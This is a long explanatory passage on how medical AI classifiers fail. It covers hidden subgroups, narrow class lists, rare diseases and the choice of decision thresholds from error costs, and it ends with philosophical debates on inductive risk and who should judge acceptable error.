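A classifier can also perform poorly for patients whose disease is one of its classes. Lung cancer, for example, includes solid and partly solid tumours, in the centre of the lung or at its edge, and these look different on a scan. If developers label them all "lung cancer", the test results will mainly reflect the most common kinds. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) calls this problem hidden stratification, meaning that the data contain unrecognised subsets of cases that can affect training, measured performance and patients' outcomes.

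Their most worrying example is pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the chest and a lung collapses. Doctors commonly treat it with a tube called a chest drain. The researchers took an existing neural network trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 conditions. When a radiologist looked through its errors, he noticed that many of the cases it had missed had no drain. The researchers then divided all the pneumothorax cases in the test data by whether a drain was visible, and 80% had one.

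The network's AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. A positive result was correct 90% of the time when there was a drain and 60% of the time when there wasn't. It had apparently learned to recognise the drain, which is easy to see and was present in most of its examples. But a patient with a drain is already being treated and is usually out of danger, while an untreated pneumothorax can kill. The overall AUROC of 0.87 gives no hint of this. (If both groups had been compared with the same healthy patients, the overall figure should have been about 0.91, so the groups were perhaps not tested in quite the same way.)

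Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found gaps in two other datasets as well.

| Class | Measure | Whole class | Weakest subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | AUROC | 0.87 | No chest drain: 0.77 |
| Hip fracture | Sensitivity | 98.1% | Subtle fractures: 90.0%; cervical fractures: 91.1% |
| "Abnormal" limb X-ray | AUROC | 0.91 | Degenerative joint disease: 0.76 |

The hip fracture network had a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.994 but missed about 12 of 643 fractures. Roughly 7 of those 12 were cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone and made up 13% of all the fractures.

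Degenerative joint disease was the most common subtype examined in the limb X-rays, so rarity does not explain the result there, but its labels were poor. A radiologist who checked the dataset found that only 60% of degenerative cases had originally been labeled abnormal, compared with 92% of fractures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports. A gap between subtypes is dangerous only when the neglected subtype is itself dangerous, and they doubt that this one matters to patients because degenerative disease is rarely urgent.

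One remedy is to label every subtype, at least in the test data, but someone has to think of the subtypes first. A full list would have to cover diagnosis, appearance, patient characteristics and treatment, and it can go out of date when new treatments leave new marks on images. Looking through errors, as the radiologist did with the chest X-rays, takes less work but depends on a person noticing a pattern, and a rare subtype may produce too few errors for a pattern to appear.

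Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an automatic method. They grouped test images by the network's internal representations and compared a group with many errors against a group with few. For pneumothorax, drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group, a difference that would have led an investigator to the problem. For the limb X-rays, the two groups had similar rates of degenerative disease.

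*Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that methods for improving a model's results on its worst subgroup generally assume that someone can identify the subgroups, at least approximately, but hospital records often lack the necessary information. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that comparing test results by age or sex won't expose a weakness caused by something nobody recorded. It also notes that automatic grouping may miss such a weakness. Training teaches networks to ignore variation that doesn't help with the task, so their internal representations may have discarded the differences an investigator is looking for.

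### What a negative result covers

IDx-DR, the diabetic retinopathy software that the FDA authorised in 2018, has a carefully defined negative class. Its trial graded participants on the ETDRS scale, a standard severity scale for retinopathy. According to the copy of the FDA's decision summary in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, participants counted as positive if they were at level 35 or above or had diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina. They counted as negative if they were at levels 10 to 20 and did not have the swelling. The negative class therefore includes people with mild retinopathy as well as people with none.

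It also includes people with any other eye disease. FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* warns that the software is designed to detect only diabetic retinopathy and that patients should not rely on it for anything else. The FDA names glaucoma specifically, because people with diabetes may have a higher risk of it, and advises these patients to see an eye care provider for separate glaucoma screening. Federal regulations (eCFR) require the labelling of all such devices to warn against screening for conditions beyond their indicated uses.

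A woman with diabetes may have healthy retinal blood vessels and early glaucoma. IDx-DR would correctly classify her as, in the American Academy of Ophthalmology's wording, "negative for more than mild diabetic retinopathy", and recommend another screening in 12 months. In a trial she would count as a true negative. If she takes the result to mean that her eyes are fine and skips her glaucoma check, she may lose sight that treatment could have saved. The primary outcomes of IDx's trial were sensitivity and specificity, so we cannot tell from it how many people would make that mistake.

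A tool that screens for one disease can class eyes with other abnormalities as normal. *Fundus camera and artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy screening* (Dias, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study at a shelter for older people in São Paulo, which photographed 76 eyes of 38 residents, 15 of whom had confirmed diabetes. A retinal specialist found no diabetic retinopathy in any eye that could be graded, but found abnormalities in 70 of the 76 eyes. The most common were suspected glaucoma (24 eyes) and clouding that suggested cataract (22 eyes). EyerMaps, the AI system that analysed the same photographs, classed 54 eyes as normal, but 52 of those were abnormal.

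The system was not trained to find most of these conditions, so the result doesn't measure how well it detects diabetic retinopathy. Dias and colleagues present it as an example of the risk of using a disease-specific tool as a general screen. They argue that the tool could still help decide which patients to see first, because 18 of the 22 eyes it flagged (82%) were abnormal. But 92% of all the eyes were abnormal, so picking eyes at random would be expected to do better.

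### Rare diseases and a system with 21 categories

Rare diseases are the most likely to be missing from a class set, because developers can't train or test a class without examples of it. Even listed classes can have very few examples. In the ISIC competition, more than half of the 25,331 training images showed moles, while two of the eight classes had fewer than 300 images each.

Chowhan, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Internal Validation of an AI‐Assisted Clinical Decision Support System*, describe a longer list with even thinner classes. They built their system for a telemedicine centre in rural Rajasthan, India, where a health worker enters the patient's symptoms and vital signs and a doctor consults by video. The system suggests one of 21 broad disease categories, along with a specific diagnosis, medicines and advice. The doctor can edit all of these and must approve any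 medicine before the system issues a prescription. The system's prediction model could handle only ten classes, so the developers split the task into two stages to cover all 21.

The data came from 4,401 consultations. Respiratory disease accounted for 24.2% of them, or about 1,065. Two categories had five records and two had fewer. Chowhan and colleagues report a maximum imbalance of 1,065 to 1, which implies the smallest category had a single record.

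The researchers divided the records into five parts, trained the system on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. When a category's only record is in the test part, the training data contain no example of it, so the system cannot learn that category even though it is on the list. The four sparsest categories hold at most 15 records between them, so getting every one wrong would lower the headline accuracy of 87.2% by only about 0.3 percentage points.

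Chowhan and colleagues make no performance claims for the two smallest categories. They write that a low-confidence alert handles such patients by prompting the doctor to look more carefully. However, the alert appears only when the probability of the top category is below 0.45. A patient with a rare disease that resembles a chest infection might get a probability of 0.80 for "respiratory", and the doctor would see no alert. The skin classifier had the same problem when it labelled a Merkel cell carcinoma as a mole with high confidence.

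The alert does pick out harder cases. In testing, it flagged 14.5% of consultations, and the system's category was wrong in 38.5% of those, compared with 8.4% of the rest. But far more consultations went unflagged, and they produced more errors in total, about 316 compared with 246 (calculated from the percentages). A doctor who relied on the alert would have had no warning of more than half of the system's errors.

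It is also unclear how far to trust the probabilities behind the alert. Chowhan and colleagues report a low calibration error of 0.054 in their results, but say in their limitations that they did not calculate it.

Each label was the consulting doctor's final impression, recorded after the doctor had seen the system's suggestion, and nobody checked it independently. If a doctor accepted a wrong suggestion, the label would match it and the error would count as a success. The researchers also mapped every diagnosis to one of the 21 categories before testing, so the test included no patients who fit none of them and could not show what happens to such patients.

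The system suggests medicines as well as a category, so its errors could affect treatment. It finds the medicines by looking up the five most similar past consultations. For a patient whose disease appears once in the records, at least four of those five would come from people with something else. Chowhan and colleagues validated only the choice of category and did not separately test the suggested medicines. They list checks for drug interactions, unsafe combinations with other conditions, and doses for children as work to complete before wider use. Until then, the main safeguard is approval by a doctor, who can do little physical examination over video.

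### The case for a short list

Developers have good reasons to keep the list of classes short. Merging or dropping rare classes leaves more examples for each class that remains. A short list is also much easier to validate. The special controls reproduced by Innolitics require a maker of retinal software to measure sensitivity, specificity and predictive values for every endpoint the device reports. IDx enrolled 900 people with diabetes, and 198 of the 819 it could fully analyse had the target condition. Even with that many cases, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.9% to 92.9%. A trial would need about 198,000 participants to find 198 cases of a disease that affects one person in a thousand.

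Covering every diagnosis may be unrealistic. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) estimates that full diagnostic coverage at the level of detail specialists use would take 50,000 to 150,000 separate classifiers, and that the devices cleared so far cover less than 1% of that. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a separate classifier. The paper multiplies the number of diseases by subtypes, severity stages, patient groups and equipment types, but a single network can often handle several of these at once. Its more conservative count is 4,500 to 18,750, still far more than anyone is likely to validate one at a time.

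Some developers are gradually adding classes. *Clinical validation of artificial intelligence algorithms* tests UPRETINA, which looks for five conditions in retinal photographs, including diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma and macular degeneration. That would help the woman with early glaucoma but not the patients in New Delhi, because the five conditions don't include leukaemic retinopathy or optic atrophy from a tumour. Adding an "other" class doesn't fully solve this, since developers can train it only on the unusual cases they have collected, and the next one may look different. Methods that try to recognise unfamiliar cases and decline to classify them are a separate safeguard, but they have failures of their own.

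The harm from a short list of classes depends largely on what care the patient would otherwise have had. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* cites studies in which more than half of people with diabetes missed their recommended annual eye examination, even in rich countries. A test for one disease helps someone who would otherwise have had no examination, as long as they don't mistake it for a full eye examination.

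The same test can leave patients worse off if they would otherwise have seen an ophthalmologist. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, an ophthalmologist examined the patients and noted possible risk factors for glaucoma, in the optic nerve or eye pressure, in 24% of them. These were not diagnoses, and only one ophthalmologist recorded them, but software limited to diabetic retinopathy would have reported none of them. Some screening programmes could have no specialist check the software's negative results. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* describes workflows in which staff accept those results without review and an ophthalmologist sees only the positive ones. A patient whose disease is not one the software detects, and does not resemble one, would go home without a specialist having looked at the photograph.

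## How is an acceptable level of error calculated?

After developers settle on the classes and labels, they still have to decide how readily the classifier should flag a patient. A lower threshold catches more people with the condition, but it also flags more people without it. In 1975 the American physicians Pauker and Kassirer worked out how to balance these effects when deciding whether to treat. Their method calculates the threshold from an estimate of how much harm each kind of error does.

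### The treatment threshold

Suppose a patient has a disease with probability p, and a doctor must either treat or not. If the patient has the disease, treatment brings a benefit B, which is how much better off the patient is with treatment than without it. If the patient does not have the disease, treatment does harm H, through side effects, cost and worry. The expected benefit of treating is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H, so the doctor should treat when

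p × B > (1 − p) × H

which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. If missing a case is 19 times as bad as treating someone needlessly, then H is 1, B is 19, and the threshold is 1/20, or 5%.

A patient with an 8% risk should therefore receive treatment, even though they probably don't have the disease. Among 100 such patients, 8 have the disease and 92 do not. Treating all of them causes 92 units of harm, while treating none causes 152 units, or 19 for each of the 8 missed cases.

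Many classifiers use a default threshold of 50%, which puts each patient in whichever of two classes is more probable. This threshold is right only when the two errors are equally bad. Under it, all 100 of these patients would get a negative result and go untreated, causing 60 extra units of harm. The default does more harm to patients whose risk is higher but still below 50%. Among 100 patients with a 40% risk, treating nobody does 760 units of harm and treating everybody does 60.

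The default threshold of 50% can also cause a classifier to flag very few patients. *Integrated nutritional–inflammatory and frailty-based model for mortality risk stratification following hip fracture* describes a model that predicts death after hip fracture surgery. At that threshold, its sensitivity was 12.8% for death within a year and 8.2% for death within 30 days. Lowering the threshold to 20% raised the sensitivity for death within 30 days to 65.8%, with a specificity of 68.3%.

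B depends on how well the treatment works. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017) points out that the original formula leaves out the risk that treatment fails. If treatment fails half the time, B drops from 19 to about 9.5 and the threshold rises to about 9.5%, so the patient with an 8% risk should no longer be treated.

The formula also needs changing when a classifier predicts a future event. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) discuss patients who have had a blood clot and may have another. If "disease" means having the next clot, the calculation counts that clot twice, once in the probability of disease and once in the harm that disease does. They recommend treating when the risk of the event without treatment exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the share of events that treatment prevents.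 For example, if a drug causes serious bleeding in 2% of people and prevents 80% of clots (both invented figures), the threshold is 2.5% for a patient who considers a bleed as bad as a clot, and 5% for one who considers it twice as bad.

Doctors can often order another test before deciding whether to treat. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability is below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing if it is above the higher one.

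### Choosing a point on the ROC curve

An ROC curve plots a classifier's sensitivity against its false-positive rate (1 − specificity) at every possible threshold, so choosing a threshold means choosing a point on the curve. The area under the curve is called the AUROC.

Imagine starting with a threshold so high that the classifier flags nobody, then lowering it in small steps. Each step raises sensitivity a little and the false-positive rate a little. If the prevalence is π, the benefit of a step is π × B × (rise in sensitivity), and its harm is (1 − π) × H × (rise in false-positive rate). It is worth continuing until the two are equal, which happens where

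slope of the curve = (H / B) × (1 − π) / π

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) give the same rule in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*. In the earlier example, 3% of the 10,000 patients had the condition. If missing a case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the best slope is (1/19) × (97/3), or about 1.7. The developers should keep lowering the threshold as long as each extra percentage point of false positives adds at least 1.7 points of sensitivity. In the specialist clinic, where 30% had the condition, 0.12 points would be enough. If the risks are calibrated, this rule and the treatment threshold give the same point.

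The recommended threshold of 10% for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, implies that missing a cancer is nine times as bad as performing an unnecessary advanced operation. The table applies that ratio to the sensitivities and specificities that Wynants and colleagues reported, scaled to 1,000 women, of whom 410 have cancer.

| Threshold | Missed cancers | Unnecessary advanced operations | Total harm at 9 to 1 | Youden index |
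|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8 | 230 | 304 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 12 | 177 | 288 | 0.67 |
| 31% | 49 | 89 | 531 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 98 | 59 | 945 | 0.66 |

Of the four thresholds, 10% causes the least harm, as the formula predicts. The default of 50% causes more than three times as much.

The last column shows the Youden index (sensitivity + specificity − 1), a popular way to choose a threshold without discussing how harmful each type of error is. Researchers often call the threshold with the highest index "optimal". Here that threshold is 31%, which would miss about 49 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 12.

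Choosing the threshold with the highest Youden index still involves an assumption about how harmful a missed case is relative to a false alarm. The index is highest where the ROC curve has a slope of 1, and the rule above then gives B / H = (1 − π) / π. A missed case therefore counts as 32 times as bad as a false alarm when prevalence is 3%, 2.3 times when it is 30%, and only 1.4 times among the ADNEX women. But the harm a missed cancer does to a woman does not depend on how many other women in the clinic have cancer. Smits (2010) objects in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* that a cost ratio that changes with prevalence is unlikely to represent what decision makers want.

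The hip fracture study used the Youden index to choose a threshold of 34% for death within a year, which raised sensitivity from 12.8% at the default threshold to 51.7%. But the index would give the same threshold whether a flag led to an extra visit from a nurse or to a decision against further treatment.

### When the score is not a probability

The treatment threshold applies only to calibrated probabilities, as *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* states. Epic's sepsis score is not a probability, so a threshold of 5 on it would not correspond to a 5% risk.

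The ADNEX model appears to be poorly calibrated in this table. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 31% flags about 79 more women per 1,000, of whom about 49 (roughly 60%) have cancer, although the model estimated each of these women's risk at between 31% and 50%. If its estimates had been accurate, the 50% threshold would have produced the fewest total errors, but the 31% threshold produced fewer.

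Developers sometimes distort a classifier's probabilities by rebalancing the training data for a rare disease so that it contains equal numbers of patients with and without it. Challen and colleagues warn that, without a correction, the resulting system will tend to over-diagnose the disease. If the true prevalence is 3%, rebalancing to 50% multiplies the odds of disease, p / (1 − p), by about 32. A patient with a true risk of 0.5% then gets a score of about 14%. A hospital that applied the 5% threshold to these scores would treat everyone with a true risk above about 0.16%, which could be nearly all its patients. Giving missed cases extra weight during training has a similar effect, so a developer who also lowers the threshold accounts for the harm of missed cases twice.

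Dividing the odds by 32 would undo the rebalancing. Developers who cannot recover real probabilities can still use labelled data to choose a threshold. They count the errors at each threshold, weight each error by how serious it is, and choose the threshold with the lowest total. This works for any score that ranks patients well, provided the calculation uses the prevalence among the patients the hospital will use the classifier on.

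### Expected risk for medical devices

Haimerl and Reich (2025), in *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, propose that manufacturers use this kind of total to judge their products. They define the expected risk at a threshold s as

ER(s) = w_FP × N × FPR(s) + w_FN × P × FNR(s)

P and N are the numbers of people with and without the condition. FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates, and the two weights w are the costs of each error. Dividing by w_FP × N leaves the best threshold unchanged and gives a simpler formula:

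FPR(s) + c × FNR(s), where c = (w_FN × P) / (w_FP × N)

Haimerl and Reich call c the risk ratio. It combines the prevalence with the cost ratio, which is how many times as bad a missed case is as a false alarm. At a prevalence of 3%, a c of 10 means that a missed case is more than 300 times as bad as a false alarm, not ten times. A cost ratio of 19 at the same prevalence gives a c of only about 0.6.

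To find out how much the choice of threshold matters, they varied c from 1/16 to 16. They wrote two equations for how the error rates change with the threshold and adjusted them to imitate four classifiers of different quality, without using patients or a trained model. For each classifier, the table gives the harm at a default threshold divided by the lowest possible harm.

| Risk ratio c | Most accurate classifier | Least accurate classifier |
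|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 1.30 | 1.51 |
| 8 | 1.77 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 1.98 | 2.96 |
| 16 | 2.58 | 4.55 |

At a risk ratio of 10, the default threshold causes roughly twice as much harm as the best threshold for the most accurate classifier, and nearly three times as much for the least accurate. Moving to the best threshold would raise the most accurate classifier's sensitivity from about 96% to 99% and its false-positive rate from about 4% to 15% (calculated from the paper's equations).

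The largest losses in the table are a little misleading. For the least accurate classifier at a ratio of 16, the best threshold is zero, which means flagging everybody. The 4.55 therefore shows that using no classifier and flagging everybody would be better than using this one at its default threshold. The default here is the threshold that would be best if c were 1, which is also the one with the highest Youden index. A 50% probability threshold could do much worse than this default when a disease is rare and missing it is serious.

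Haimerl and Reich also convert expected risk into a "weighted balanced accuracy", where higher is better. Their printed formula mistakenly applies c, the weight for missed cases, to specificity instead of sensitivity. The correct formula is (specificity + c × sensitivity) / (1 + c). This mistake does not affect the figures in the table, which come from the expected-risk formula.

They argue that European law already points towards this approach, because it requires manufacturers to reduce the risks of a medical device as far as possible. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing those risks, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. A false negative is not itself a harm under the standard, since a missed disease may progress slowly or another test may catch it. The weight w_FN should therefore include the chance that a false negative leads to harm. If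 a hospital adds a second test that catches most missed cases, w_FN falls and the classifier's best threshold rises, even though its error rates have not changed.

Few researchers seem to take the costs of errors into account. Haimerl and Reich looked at 30 papers on medical classifiers from 2021 and 2022 and found one that did. *BCMM*, a paper about a breast MRI model, recommends choosing thresholds based on the relative costs of errors but reports its own results at the default threshold.

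### Several classes

With more than two classes, a single cost ratio is not enough, because each wrong class can lead to a different wrong treatment. Developers can write a cost table with a row for each true class and a column for each output. For each patient, they multiply each cost in a column by the probability of that row's class, then add the products. The classifier should output the class whose column has the lowest total.

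Carpal tunnel syndrome, the compression of a nerve at the wrist, is a convenient example. Sahin, Ulutas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Ensemble Learning for Robust Severity Stratification of Carpal Tunnel Syndrome*, built a model that classes cases as mild, moderate or severe. Mild cases get splints and physiotherapy, moderate cases a steroid injection, and severe cases surgery. Suppose the costs are as follows (all invented):

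| True class | Output: mild | Output: moderate | Output: severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Moderate | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Severe | 20 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of a mild case, 30% of a moderate case and 10% of a severe one. The expected loss from outputting "mild" is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.3. For "moderate" it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.7, and for "severe" it is 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.3. The best output is "moderate" because it has the lowest expected loss, even though the case is probably mild. A classifier that always chose the most probable class would output "mild", and the patient would be sent home with a splint.

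The same table can compare whole classifiers. Sahin and colleagues tested their model on 305 cases. It classed 273 correctly, put 29 in an adjacent class and called 3 severe cases mild. (Their headline accuracy of 91.15% would mean 278 correct, so the two sets of figures do not quite match.) Compare it with an invented rival that makes fewer errors but more dangerous ones:

| | Correct | Adjacent class (cost 1) | Severe called mild (cost 20) | Accuracy | Total harm |
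|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sahin and colleagues' model | 273 | 29 | 3 | 89.5% | 89 |
| Invented rival | 280 | 15 | 10 | 91.8% | 215 |

The rival does more than twice as much harm, even though it is more accurate. It is worse whenever calling a severe case mild is more than twice as bad as an adjacent error, so the result does not depend on the exact figure of 20.

Writing the costs down also exposes judgements that prose can hide. Sahin and colleagues say the most undesirable outcome is for a patient who needs surgery to get no referral. Yet they describe their model's pattern of errors as clinically advantageous because it misses severe disease rather than falsely reporting it. Under the costs above, the opposite pattern would be better. They also say that errors between adjacent classes pose no risk to patients, but a severe case classed as moderate would get an injection instead of an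 operation. A more careful table would give that error a higher cost than classing a mild case as moderate.

Cost tables grow quickly with the number of classes. Three classes have six possible errors, while the 21 categories in the Rajasthan telemedicine system have 420. Cost tables also cannot protect patients whose disease is missing from the class set.

### Insensitivity to impact

Challen and colleagues use the term "insensitivity to impact" for predictions made without accounting for how false positives and false negatives affect patients in the setting where clinicians use the predictions. Their example is a system that maximises its accuracy by classifying benign lesions correctly while occasionally missing a malignant one. Challen (2019), in *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence*, says this happened in the comparison with dermatologists mentioned earlier, where the classifier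 was more accurate than the doctors overall but missed more malignant disease.

A programmer would find no bug in such a system. Harmless moles are more common than cancers, so classifying moles correctly improves its accuracy more than classifying cancers correctly.

Challen and colleagues recommend including the costs of errors in training. Developers can instead train a model for accurate probabilities and apply the costs afterwards, through a threshold or a cost table. A hospital can then change the costs without retraining the model, but this approach depends on good calibration. Including costs in training may help when a model cannot fit all patients equally well, because training then prioritises reducing the errors that matter most. Isabel, a diagnostic support system that Challen and colleagues describe, uses a cruder method, reordering its suggestions using a category of "can't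 miss diagnoses". This requires no cost figures, but it does not settle how improbable a dangerous disease must be before a doctor can stop looking for it.

### Where the cost figures come from

All these methods need a number for how much worse one error is than another. Credible numbers are hard to find, partly because someone must decide whose losses to count and partly because the losses come in different units. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, give the example of a woman with a high inherited risk of breast cancer who is considering having both breasts removed. There is no obvious way to put the psychological and social harm of that operation on the same scale as a probability of cancer.

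Health economists try to use a common unit. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* measures benefit and harm in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. It converts them to money and adjusts for the price of treatment:

benefit = (value of a QALY × QALYs gained) − treatment cost

harm = (value of a QALY × QALYs lost) + treatment cost

Suppose a QALY is worth $50,000 and treatment costs $1,000. Treatment gives a sick patient an extra half a QALY, while a healthy patient loses 0.01 QALY, or about four days. The benefit is $24,000, the harm is $1,500, and the threshold is 5.9%. If the healthy patient loses eleven days instead of four, the threshold is 9.4%. A patient with an 8% risk should have treatment under the first estimate but not under the second, and few studies could measure side effects precisely enough to tell which estimate is right.

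Thresholds can also come from clinicians' own judgements. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very probable, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy. It tests a way to estimate thresholds from these intuitive judgements. The results may not agree with the formula. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that clinicians have made little use of the threshold model because its thresholds often look implausibly different from what doctors do. They suspect that double counting explains part of the difference, so the doctors may not always be the ones in error.

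Nixon and colleagues rearrange the formula so that no figure is needed in advance. For a patient with risk p, treatment is worthwhile if missing the disease is more than (1 − p) / p times as bad as treating needlessly. They apply this to a healthy 40-year-old woman who has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics would be justified only if leaving her untreated were more than about 16 times as bad as treating her unnecessarily. Nixon and colleagues doubt that the effects on her health differ by that much, and they think money and antibiotic resistance count against treatment. They recommend waiting, as current guidelines do, without putting a figure on any of these factors.

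A rough estimate of the risk ratio is often good enough. In Haimerl and Reich's calculations, a threshold chosen for a ratio of 1 did only 7% to 11% more harm than necessary when the true ratio was 2. A small error in the ratio changes treatment only for patients close to the threshold, for whom treating and not treating are almost equally good. In the rest of their table, larger errors do much more harm.

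In response to the objection that experts will never agree on a cost ratio, *Design of Early Validation Trials of Biomarkers* argues that every classification rule implies one, so researchers should at least work out what theirs is and check that it is not absurd. The hip fracture model's default threshold of 50% would fail that check if a flag led only to closer monitoring, because it would imply that missing a patient who will die within a year is no worse than unnecessarily monitoring one who will survive.

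## Who should decide how many errors are acceptable?

The developer, the hospital, the doctor or the patient has to judge how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. In the 1950s, philosophers argued about whether scientists must make moral judgements to do their work. Some said they must, because scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Others wanted scientists to report probabilities and let other people act on them. Developers face much the same choice when they decide whether their software should output a class or a probability.

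### Accepting a hypothesis

Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge the evidence strong enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that this judgement depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should want very strong evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison, but they can accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is sound, because a mistake about the buckles would do little harm. He concludes that ethical judgements are part of the scientific method. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", a term from Carl Hempel.

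Anyone who acts on a classifier's output accepts some chance that it is wrong. If a hospital acts on the output "no sepsis" for a patient whose risk is 4%, someone has decided, knowingly or not, that a 4% chance of being wrong is small enough.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agrees that anyone who accepts a hypothesis must weigh the consequences of error. But he denies that accepting hypotheses is a scientist's job, because the consequences depend on what people do with them. In his example, a batch of polio vaccine might contain active virus, and the consequences of wrongly assuming it is safe differ for a doctor deciding whether to give it to a child and a veterinarian deciding whether to give it to a pet monkey.

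Suppose the chance of contamination is 1 in 1,000 (all figures here are invented). Using the vaccine is worthwhile if injecting active virus is less than 999 times as bad as leaving the patient unvaccinated. The veterinarian might put the ratio at 100 and use the vaccine, while the doctor puts it at 10,000 and refuses. No single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" would suit them both. If everyone used the doctor's stricter standard, the veterinarian would reject a vaccine worth using. Jeffrey proposes that the scientist either give both of them the probability or make a separate decision for each use.

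Rudner had anticipated this proposal. He argues that a scientist who reports a probability of 1 in 1,000 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 1 in 1,000, and could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey replies that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. Still, he counts the objection among the most serious against his view, and he admits that his account looks nothing like ordinary science. Physics books, for instance, list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

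### Error costs in training

Under Jeffrey's division of labour, scientists must finish their part before anyone weighs the errors. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argues that developers of classifiers often can't do this because they weigh the errors while building the model. Training searches for the version of the model with the lowest total loss. In cost-sensitive training, the developers first write a table that assigns a penalty to each kind of error. If they change the penalties, the same data will produce a different model.

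A doctor may be unable to undo that choice later. In an invented example, developers have records of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer, and the model must be simple enough to use only one of two blood tests. Test A finds 90 of the cancers and falsely flags 200 people. Test B finds 70 and falsely flags 50. If both errors count equally, A has a loss of 210 and B a loss of 80, so training selects B. If a missed cancer counts ten times as much as a false alarm, A has a loss of 300 and B a loss of 350, so training selects A. A doctor who receives the model built on B cannot find the 20 additional cancers by changing the error weights, because the model does not use test A.

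The training data record who had cancer, but not how bad it is to miss a case. Karaca concludes that developers have to make a social value judgement and should base it on how much risk the intended users can tolerate. Giving every error the same weight is also a value judgement, because it treats a missed cancer as no worse than a false alarm.

His main example is a bank that sorts loan applicants into low and high risk. If the bank cares more about growth than security, its developers should treat rejecting a good customer as the worse error. That ranking reflects the bank's priorities, and the applicants have no say in it. The same problem could arise in medicine, where the hospital is the user but the patient suffers most from a missed case. For cancer, Karaca says patient safety should guide developers. But a hospital might also care about staff time and its budget, and its preferences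 would then differ from the patient's.

Karaca keeps part of Jeffrey's position. He thinks measuring how well a model fits the test data involves no social values, which enter only when someone asks whether the fit is good enough for the intended use.

### A model that reports only probabilities

The bank's model outputs "accept" or "reject" without a probability, and Karaca mentions probabilistic models only in a footnote. His argument is weaker for a model such as ADNEX, which estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Developers can train such a model to make its probabilities as accurate as possible, and let whoever acts on those probabilities decide how bad each kind of error is. This is close to what Jeffrey wanted. But some judgements about error remain, and they differ in importance.

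One concerns the measure of accuracy used in training. A common choice is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted risk p and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for none). It appears to have nothing to do with the cost of errors, but it can be rewritten as a sum of those costs. Suppose a doctor treats patients whose predicted risk is at or above a threshold t. That threshold is right if a missed case costs 1 − t and a needless treatment costs t. A patient with the disease goes untreated at every threshold above p, so the average cost over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

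∫ from p to 1 of (1 − t) dt = (1 − p)² / 2

A patient without the disease receives needless treatment at every threshold up to p, which costs on average

∫ from 0 to p of t dt = p² / 2

Both results are half the Brier score, so developers who train on it give equal weight to every possible threshold. Log loss, another common measure, gives more weight to extreme thresholds, and counts a threshold of 1% about 25 times as heavily as one of 50%. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) connects both measures in a similar way to decision curves, which plot how useful a model's decisions would be at each threshold.

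This judgement probably matters little for a model flexible enough to match the true risks, because both measures are at their best when the predictions equal those risks. A cruder model will get some risks wrong, and the choice of measure influences which ones. For ovarian tumours, with a threshold near 10%, confusing a risk of 80% with one of 90% would not change anyone's operation, yet the Brier score penalises that error as heavily as one of the same size near the threshold.

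The labels involve a more serious judgement. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists take inductive risks long before they accept a theory, including when they classify their data. She discusses a 1978 study in which Dow Chemical toxicologists gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and looked for liver tumours. Pathologists evaluated the same slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and reached different tumour counts. In the last evaluation, which the paper industry had requested, seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify the abnormalities, so they took majority votes.

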